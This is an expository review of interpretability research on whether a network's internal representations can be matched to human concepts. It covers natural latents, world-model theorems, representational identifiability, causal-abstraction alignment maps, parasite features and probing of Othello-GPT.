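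Small differences between two agents' predictions can lead to very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes a hypothetical channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The first agent's natural latent is the million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty. Yet their predictions differ by only about 50 bits in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much evidence it takes to distinguish them.

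Wentworth and Lorell suggested several repairs, such as a different measure of closeness or a standard recipe for choosing each agent's latent. With their recipe, the two latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. They later proved a general bound for this recipe, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) shows that if the same latent stays natural for a mixture of models when the mixture's weights change, it is approximately natural for each model separately.

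### Do the conditions hold for "cat"?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds learning about the same environment settle on roughly the same concepts. Natural latents give a possible reason. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity has reason to use it for prediction. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that must cope with losing some of its inputs has reason to track it. As evidence that people share concepts, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth acknowledged that a network's concepts could in principle be so different from ours that no faithful map exists, though he did not expect this.

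The concept "cat" plausibly satisfies redundancy, because a view of the head is usually enough to recognize a cat, and so is a view of the body a minute later. It fails mediation, because the two views also share the cat's color, size and posture. But translation from the AI to the person requires only the AI's latent to satisfy mediation. That latent can be the AI's whole description of the scene, including all those details. If the AI predicts well, its latent should come close to satisfying mediation, since missing any connection between the two views would make its predictions worse. The theorem therefore supports Christiano's assumption for ordinary cats.

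However, the theorem does not limit how complicated the function g can be. The AI's latent could be the pixels in X₁. Then g would be a complete procedure for recognizing cats in images, and the network might contain nothing simpler that corresponds to a cat.

The hacked camera is a harder case. If X₁ and X₂ are two stretches of footage from that camera, redundancy requires the latent to be computable from the footage. A perfect forgery and a real cat produce the same footage, so the latent has the same value for both. It represents "the video shows a cat", which is what the observation-based map reports. A latent for "a cat is in the room" would need parts that the forgery doesn't control, such as a second camera or a pressure sensor in the floor. The assumption of equal predictions may also fail here, because Christiano's AI may predict the false footage better than people can.

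### Recovering a world model from behavior

A map from an AI's world model can exist only if the AI has a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have one if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent observes in full. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can reach every state from every other.

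A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete every stage of a repair or find an engineer. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

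|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the true probability is 0.3 and the agent is perfect on goals with up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.065. If the agent achieves half the best possible success rate on those goals, the bound rises to about 0.092. If the agent is perfect on goals with up to 10,001 subgoals, the bound is about 0.0065.

The method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. A robot must choose between two ways to succeed: the door opens at most 30 times in 100 presses, or it opens more often. A competent robot chooses the likelier one. Raising or lowering the threshold until the robot's choice changes gives an estimate of how often the button works.

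Agents that optimize only for the next state don't need a world model, because the same behavior can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. The method for recovering a world model can work even when an agent doesn't fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound meaningless, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

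This doesn't show that the agent's model uses human concepts. The method produces a table of probabilities for moving between states, and the experimenter chooses the states in advance. If they include "cat in the room", the experimenter must already have a way to state goals about cats that the agent understands. If the states are video frames, the table has entries for frames but none for cats. The method uses only the agent's behavior, so it doesn't show how the activations represent the world or whether the agent uses its model to plan.

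The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, so it also does not cover hidden facts, such as whether a camera has been hacked. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, although random behavior makes the recovered model less accurate. This makes it more plausible that capable AI systems contain a world model to translate into human concepts, but the experimenter still needs a separate method for doing so.

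### Language models with the same outputs

Theorems about language models apply directly to activations. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Its final layer turns the text x into a list of activations f(x), and the model has a list of weights g(y) for each token y. It multiplies the matching entries of the two lists, adds the results to get a score f(x)·g(y), and gives the token a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

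Different activations can produce the same score. If the activations are f(x) = (3, 1) and the weights are g(y) = (2, 4), the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. Doubling the first activation and halving the first weight gives (6, 1) and (1, 4), and the score is still 10. If two models have the same number of final activations and give exactly the same probabilities for every text, then under a condition called diversity their activations can differ only by a reversible linear transformation like this one. That is, f(x) = A f̃(x), where f̃ gives the second model's activations and A is an invertible matrix. Diversity requires the activations and the weights to vary in every dimension. This is plausible for language models, which usually have many more tokens than final activations.

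In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the requirements of diversity and equal size. The linear relation then holds for the part of the activations that affects the output, while the rest can differ arbitrarily. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none. For example, suppose a linear probe on one model's activations for a text can predict how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" if the question were added at the end. Then a linear probe can do the same for every model with identical outputs.

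Therefore, if one model has a direction for "cat" in the part that affects its output, every model with identical outputs has a matching direction. But the probe in this example predicts the model's answer, which may be wrong, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a separate direction for whether the cat is really there. The theorem also doesn't distinguish meaningful concepts from other patterns, since the same mathematics would apply to a regular pattern among strings of random characters.

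Trained language models don't meet the requirement of identical outputs. Two models would meet it if both matched the true distribution of text exactly, but Marconato and colleagues explain that this may be impossible because the formula gives every string a probability above zero, while some strings never occur in real text. Different models also often divide text into different tokens, which the theorem doesn't cover.

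### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that the guarantee does not extend to models with nearly equal outputs. For example, the weights for each label in an image classifier might form an arrow of length ρ, and the activations for each image might point closer to the correct label's arrow than to any other. A second classifier could assign the same arrows to different labels, with its activations changed to match. "Cat" might then lie between "dog" and "horse" in the first model and between "ship" and "truck" in the second. As ρ grows, both models give almost all the probability to the correct label, so their outputs become nearly equal, but their activations stay as different as before.

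Nielsen and colleagues calculated this for pairs of models with increasing ρ:

| Arrow length ρ | KL divergence between outputs | Linear similarity of activations (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, showed similar shuffling. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The two performed almost equally well, but the linear similarity of their activations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because their outputs differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, and each network had only two final activations in which to arrange ten classes.

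These examples are stronger evidence against convergence than against the existence of a map. Each classifier still has a separate region for cats, so a person could find the concept in either. But a linear map fitted to one classifier may not work on the other, and the relations between concepts may differ.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between outputs that accounts for differences in the probabilities of unlikely labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the activations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of final activations and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. For a model with 4,000 final activations, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/8,000. Even the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar activations. All these results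 concern only the final layer, and equivalent theorems for earlier layers remain an open problem.

### When a block keeps its causal meaning

A network may represent a concept with a group of activations, called a block. For example, one block might represent a cat's position and posture. Some theorems show that a learning method will recover the whole block, but they don't determine which coordinates it will use inside the block. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether an intervention on the block keeps its meaning when those coordinates change.

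One theorem concerns causal abstractions in which each human concept depends on its own block of coordinates, and setting the block to a value sets the concept. A reversible change of coordinates T preserves every abstraction of this kind exactly when T = σ ∘ D, where D changes coordinates only within blocks and σ moves coordinates to new positions. Researchers must also keep track of where each block has moved.

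Mixing two blocks can destroy this structure without losing any information. Let x₁ be 1 if there is a cat in the room and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if the light is on and 0 if not. Replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and keep y₂ = x₂. The new variables together still determine whether there is a cat. But the cat no longer has its own block, because removing it now means setting y₁ equal to y₂, so the correct change depends on whether the light is on.

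This limits what the theorems imply about language models. The matrix A can mix any of the final activations, so even two models with identical outputs may not store "cat" in matching blocks. Researchers would first have to find coordinates that separate the concepts.

Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on autoencoders, networks that encode an input as a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. They trained a reference model and ten others on synthetic data, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data accurately. Using labeled examples, they found the block for each concept in the reference model, changed it, and transferred the change to the other models. The outputs were close to the correct ones, with a normalized squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The conditions were favorable because the autoencoders' design matched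 the process that generated the data. The theorem assumes the blocks and their link to human concepts are already known, and Zaghw and colleagues list finding them as one of the main open problems.

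## Control tests that show when a match means nothing

Researchers link activations to a human concept by searching for a match, and a flexible enough search can find one even in a network that doesn't contain the concept. To check for this, they run the same search where it should fail, such as on an untrained network. In several of these controls, the search still found a match.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

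Researchers test a claim of causal abstraction, that a network carries out a simpler algorithm, by making matching interventions on the network and the algorithm. A common example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this has two inner variables, B₁ and B₂, which record whether the objects match in the first pair and in the second. It answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

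The test swaps a variable's value between two inputs. Suppose the base input is a circle, a circle, a star and a moon, so B₁ is "match", B₂ is "no match" and the answer is "no". The source input is a square, a triangle, a heart and a heart, so B₁ is "no match", B₂ is "match" and the answer is also "no". If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes B₁ from the source, both variables are "no match", so the answer becomes "yes". The researchers then run the network on the base input and replace the activations that supposedly hold B₁ with those from the source. The network passes this swap if its answer also becomes "yes". It could not pass by copying the source's answer, which was "no".

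Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. It seems to be stronger evidence than probe accuracy, because a swap can succeed only if the changed activations affect the output.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network in which the match is easy to see. Two neurons in its first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the first two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive otherwise, so together they hold B₁. The match is rarely this easy to see in trained networks. In a network trained on the puzzle, Atticus Geiger and other colleagues found no groups of neurons that held the two variables. They did find the variables after rotating the activations, which means describing the same point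 in activation space along a new set of perpendicular axes.

Their method for finding the rotation is called distributed alignment search. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates each variable will get.
2. Start with an untrained alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns the layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates.
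3. Pick a base input and a source input, and run the algorithm with the swap to find the output it calls for.
4. Run the network on both inputs and apply φ to the activations from each. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, turn the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish its computation.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust φ so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
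6. After many rounds, measure interchange-intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training.

The search adjusts φ based only on the final output. It does not check whether the network ever uses the coordinates φ picks out when it runs without intervention.

### An alignment map can do the work itself

The original method allowed only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit the test is empty. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. Some alignment map will give a perfect score, provided that five conditions hold:

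- The inputs form a countable set, as finite strings of text and digital images do.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own coordinate in a suitable layer, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
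- The network gives the correct output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding errors, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights almost surely keeps all the information about its input.

The proof constructs a map, φ, that works much like a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, φ can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input and store it in the variable's coordinate. The spare coordinates preserve the identity of the input. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return activations that produce the output the algorithm specifies. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output.

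Such a map, like the empty grid in the Game of Life, passes a formal test even though people learn nothing from it. Christiano's uniqueness conjecture therefore has to exclude such maps.

A map that exists may still be hard to find. Sutter and colleagues tried to match a network trained on the puzzle to an algorithm whose only inner variable is a copy of the first object. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map they tried. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99 per cent on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples it scored no higher than 55 per cent, even on its training data. They concluded that the map was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

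### Untrained networks that pass

Maps for other algorithms were fairly easy to find. Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the puzzle and searched each layer for B₁ and B₂. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers with non-linear maps, but it fell substantially in the third layer with rotations. From the rotations alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. The most complex maps also scored over 80 per cent on a network whose weights were still random.

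In the language-model test, the task was to work out who receives something. After reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learn the task.

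With non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 per cent for randomly initialized models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so the score can't mean that they carry out the algorithm. The result also goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five separately trained versions of the largest model, they failed to find a match for one of them, and suspected that they had not trained the alignment map well enough.

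They also followed the largest model through training. It began to do the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer alignment map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout, even when the model's weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

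Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that training arranges the information so that a simple map can find it, which would make a simple map's success evidence of something the network has learned. But they say they can't justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may itself learn part of the task.

### Parasite features

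*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a second paper led by Denis Sutter, shows that the problem remains when researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider a network with two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. An alignment map can combine the two, so that swapping the property appears to control the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

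For example, suppose a layer of a language model describes the subject of a sentence with two activations. The first, gender, is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, but no later part of the network uses it. The second, number, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the verb is plural whenever this activation is positive. Now suppose an alignment map has picked out the diagonal direction, with the score (gender + number)/√2.

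The base sentence has a singular masculine subject, so its activations are (−3, −1) and its score is −4/√2. The source has a singular feminine subject, with activations (3, −1) and a score of 2/√2. To give the base the source's score, the swap has to move it 6/√2 along the diagonal. This adds 3 to each activation:

(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

| Sentence | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
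| Base: "the man" | −3 | −1 | Singular |
| Source: "the woman" | 3 | −1 | Singular |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 2 | Plural |

The verb becomes plural even though both subjects were singular and the network never uses gender. The opposite swap gives (0, −4), which leaves the verb singular, and a swap between two singular subjects of the same gender changes nothing. Someone who saw only these results could conclude that the network makes verbs plural when the subject is feminine.

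A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so this works only if the gap between the genders is large enough. If gender were −0.5 or 0.5, the same swap would add only 0.5 to each activation, giving (0, −0.5), and the verb would stay singular. Other linear maps can read along one direction and write along another. Such a map could read the gender difference of 1, then add 1 to gender and 3 to number, giving (0.5, 2) and a plural verb.

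Sutter and colleagues prove one theorem for linear maps in general and another for rotations. Both theorems require a direction that cleanly separates the inputs and a direction that controls the output. The theorem for linear maps also requires the inputs within each group to be fairly similar along the separating direction. Otherwise, a map that amplifies the difference between masculine and feminine subjects would also amplify the differences among feminine subjects, and a swap between two of them could change the verb. The conditions for rotations are stricter because a rotation can't amplify differences.

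### Two parasites in real models

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in trained language models. They used an alignment map that rotates all the activations and then applies a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

Their first case study used the false rule from the example, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, swapping gender strongly affected the verb's number. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap made the false rule's verb form about 17 times more probable relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 for both kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues did not establish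 why rotations did equally well there, but the rotations may also have picked out parasites.

No researcher would seriously propose that rule, but researchers have proposed the one in the second case study. To add two-digit numbers, people carry a one when the last digits sum to more than 9, and a language model might do the same. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99 per cent of such problems correctly. If it has a variable for the carry, then replacing the variable's value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map found directions that produced the expected changes.

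Two checks suggest that the model doesn't normally use those directions to add. Sutter and colleagues ran the search on nonsense versions of the variable, in which the carry changes the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The search found every one, with an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent. They also deleted the two-dimensional space that the search had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.1 per cent on average. The small drop is not conclusive, since language models sometimes compensate for a missing part.

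Sutter and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they moved activations to many points in the plane they had found with the map and recorded how the output changed. In both case studies, the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. They then repeated the test for a rule that the Pythia model does follow, that singular subjects take singular verbs. In that case, each group of inputs lay in the region that produced its own output.

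These results weaken a central reason for using interventions, which is that a successful swap should show that the network uses what a probe has found. With a parasite feature, the swap reads from one direction but changes the output through another. Suppose someone finds a variable for "cat in the room", and swapping its value makes a video model predict frames with a cat in them. The swaps would work even if the direction they read from only separated the training videos, for example by responding to cat-like pixels. So they wouldn't show that the variable gives the right answer when the camera is hacked.

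The definition's weak point is that a parasite feature has to join two causally independent directions, and Sutter and colleagues admit that causal independence is difficult to define for a neural network. They offer two signs of it. The directions may concern unrelated facts, such as gender and number, or moving along one may leave the other's effect on the output unchanged. The gender example is convincing because English grammar settles whether the directions are independent. For the carry, that judgment depends on the nonsense variables and the deletion test.

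### The dispute over interpretability illusions

The debate about such matches began three years earlier, when Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The illusion also combines two directions. The value along the first differs between the inputs but has no effect on anything later in the network. The value along the second could change the output but is dormant, meaning it is about the same for both inputs. A swap along the diagonal between the two directions uses the difference in the first to activate the second.

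A simple example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three neurons have values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first neuron has no effect and the second is always zero, so only the third determines the output. Suppose we run the network on x = 1, but replace the component of its activations along the diagonal of the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0), with the component from x = 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for x = 5, but the change came through the second neuron, which is never active when the network runs normally.

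Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2, on a task where the model must work out who receives something. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction that seemed to represent the order of the names, in a layer that earlier researchers had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They did not reject the method altogether, because they also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests of whether the model used it. Their account may explain why editing a fact in a language model sometimes works even when the edited layer doesn't appear to store the fact, since the edit may activate a dormant pathway.

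Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the test for detecting illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The test removes the part of a direction that the next set of weights ignores, then repeats the swap. If the effect becomes much smaller, the direction is supposed to be illusory. In the copying network, the third neuron is plainly the right direction, and a swap from 5 into 1 along it gives 5. After the removal, the same swap gives only 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies the direction as illusory.

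Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. In the layers where the illusion supposedly occurred, between 0 and 4.2 per cent of swaps produced the name the algorithm predicted, although GPT-2 completes 91.6 per cent of these sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the swaps shifted the relative scores of the two names. Wu and colleagues, whose own studies had found accuracies of around 85 per cent, regarded 4 per cent as a failure to find anything.

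Wu and colleagues' objections succeed against that test and weaken the evidence from GPT-2, but they are less persuasive as a defense of the matches themselves. They are right that such matches are facts about the network's geometry, but in the copying network the diagonal swap still works through a neuron that plays no part in normal operation. *Parasite Features* accepts that using an otherwise ignored direction is not a fault in itself. It objects that the map joins two unrelated directions, and its examples include directions that are active in ordinary use.

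### Many explanations for one network

Even without parasites, several explanations may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could examine every candidate explanation. They searched each network for circuits, which are subsets of its parts that reproduce its behavior, and then looked for an interpretation of each circuit. They also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm and looking for places in the network that matched it.

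In a tiny network that researchers could study exhaustively, several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. The field's usual criteria therefore do not guarantee a unique explanation, even for a network this small.

Multiple explanations need not conflict. Wu and colleagues point out that a network that computes x − x + x copies its input in two different ways, so two accounts of where it stores x can both be correct. If we only want to know whether there is a cat in the room, it also does no harm for two maps to locate the concept in different places, as long as they always agree about the cat. Méloux and colleagues studied agreement on the networks' own tasks, so their results don't show whether two matching explanations would agree on unfamiliar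 inputs.

### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers had discussed a version of this problem decades earlier. An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can stand for the computation's states and follow one another in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this definition makes carrying out a computation trivial. Suppose a computation alternates between states A and B. The atoms in a rock are never arranged the same way twice, so a person can label the rock's arrangement A in the first second, B in the next, then A again. Under this theory, the rock has carried out the computation, and with different labels it would have carried out any other computation.

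David Chalmers replied that a computation's state has parts, and that each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Those physical parts must also affect one another in the way the computation specifies, including how they would have done so if some part had been in a different state. The labels on the rock do not meet this requirement.

Causal abstraction has much the same requirements, since it assigns each variable its own coordinates and tests what happens when they change. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument. The theorem shows that causal requirements alone don't rule out an absurd match if the parts can be arbitrary re-descriptions of the system.

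Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion about implementation but deny that it makes explanations trivial. Consider a circuit for the puzzle that computes whether the first pair match, then works out the final answer in one step from all four objects, without comparing the second pair separately. Anyone who knows the first comparison and the final answer can work out the second comparison, so an invertible map can re-express the circuit as the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. According to Geiger and colleagues, the circuit does implement that algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map specifies exactly how to control the circuit. The algorithm may still be a bad explanation of how the circuit works.

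In their view, a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations. If a child solves the puzzle with faces and shapes by comparing each pair, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails, the variable the researchers found did not represent sameness in general. This is close to the requirement of reliability, which a perfect score on familiar inputs does not test.

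### Making the test harder to pass

Researchers can make a match more meaningful by adding requirements, but each requirement has a drawback. Allowing only rotations excludes the lookup tables that match untrained networks, but the search will also miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol in the direction of a vector of activations and the symbol's position in the vector's magnitude. When they wrote, they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a variable in such a non-linear way.

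The carry in Llama might be a case of this. The model adds correctly, but rotations don't reveal a carry, and a slightly more flexible map reveals a parasite. The model may store the real variable non-linearly, or it may add by some other method. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. In their 2025 paper, they recommend rotations or other linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network stores the concept linearly.

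Requiring the map to work on new inputs rules out much of the memorization. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but contained many of the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the match with the randomly initialized model disappeared. In the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect accuracy and the rotation did reasonably well. This is the clearest separation between a trained and an untrained network in their experiments, and it supports the view that the match reflects something real in the trained model.

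Parasite features can pass this test. In another experiment with Llama, Sutter and colleagues used sentences that praised or criticized something, and trained a map to control the model's judgment of the sentiment by swapping the topic between food and entertainment. On nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in training, the swaps still made the intended judgment about 37 times more probable relative to the other one. The test needs inputs that break the misleading relation between the two directions, and new words don't always do that.

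A simple baseline is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds equally well on random weights, its success on the trained network is no evidence of learning. Researchers have also applied this baseline to sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. But failure on random weights doesn't prove that a match is genuine. A false match can rely on a direction that reliably controls the output, and that direction may not exist until training creates it.

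For parasites, a better baseline is a nonsense variable in the same trained network, such as a carry that adds 7. Researchers must know of a rule that the network certainly doesn't follow to use this baseline. They can also delete the directions they have found and see whether performance drops, but if the network compensates for the loss, a variable it uses can look unnecessary. Deletion works only when the network can perform the task, so Sutter and colleagues couldn't apply it to gender and verbs, because the model never followed that rule.

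## Experiments on networks whose hidden facts are known

Control tests can expose a meaningless match, but to confirm a correct one, experimenters need to know the right answer and withhold it from the method they are testing. They can train a network on a small artificial world, such as a board game, and compute the true state of that world with an ordinary program. Or they can train a language model to give false answers or keep a secret under conditions they choose. Either way, they can check the method's results even in situations where the network's output alone would mislead a person.

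### A board game learned from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. Each move places a black or white disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue such lists with a legal move. It received only the names of squares, with no rules and no picture of a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because another version, trained without games that opened on C5, one of the four possible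 first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. They tried linear probes, which use only weighted sums, and more flexible probes with two layers. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong at the network layer where it did best.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
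|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The flexible probe gained almost nothing on the random network, so its success on the trained networks reflects something they had learned. This comparison was needed because flexible alignment maps can match even a language model with random weights.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it. This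 second result is stronger evidence that the network used the information, because such boards could not have appeared in its training.

### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is, as "mine" or "yours". A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only about 75 per cent. The network therefore stores the board more simply than the failure of the earlier linear probes had suggested.

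The two vocabularies describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them:

| Player to move | "Mine" means | "Yours" means |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | White |
| White | White | Black |

A linear probe can't translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white, even when it is given whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose a probe's score, am + bt, is above a threshold k for black discs and below it for white ones. For black discs, a + b and −a − b must both be above k, so k must be negative. For white discs, a − b and −a + b must both be below k, so k must be positive. Since k can't be both, no choice of weights works.

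Describing discs as "mine" or "yours" also made interventions simple. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. They also found that some parts of the network gathered information only from the current player's moves, and others only from the opponent's.

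This is a small example of the mismatch that worried Christiano. The human concept "black" had no direction of its own, but a short rule could define it in terms of what the network did represent. The mismatch was easy to fix because the game has few plausible sets of concepts, and researchers could immediately check a new set against the true boards.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this accuracy requires the network to have computed the state of the board. A baseline that uses only which player placed each disc, ignoring every later change of color, classified 80 per cent of squares correctly. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74 per cent, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks those changes. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline scored 81 per cent and the probe 99 per cent. Garg calculates this as 92 per cent of the possible improvement over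 the baseline.

The result holds for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen. All seven reached up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that linked their internal features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models.

The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has shortcuts for the endgame, when most empty squares are legal moves. Interventions on the board representation still worked in the endgame, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to combine several methods.

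Concepts can also be much harder to find without labels than with them. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) tested whether illegal moves could be detected from Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes trained on labeled moves separated legal from illegal ones accurately. An unsupervised detector, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, had an AUROC of about 0.68, which rose to about 0.75 with a sparse autoencoder. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

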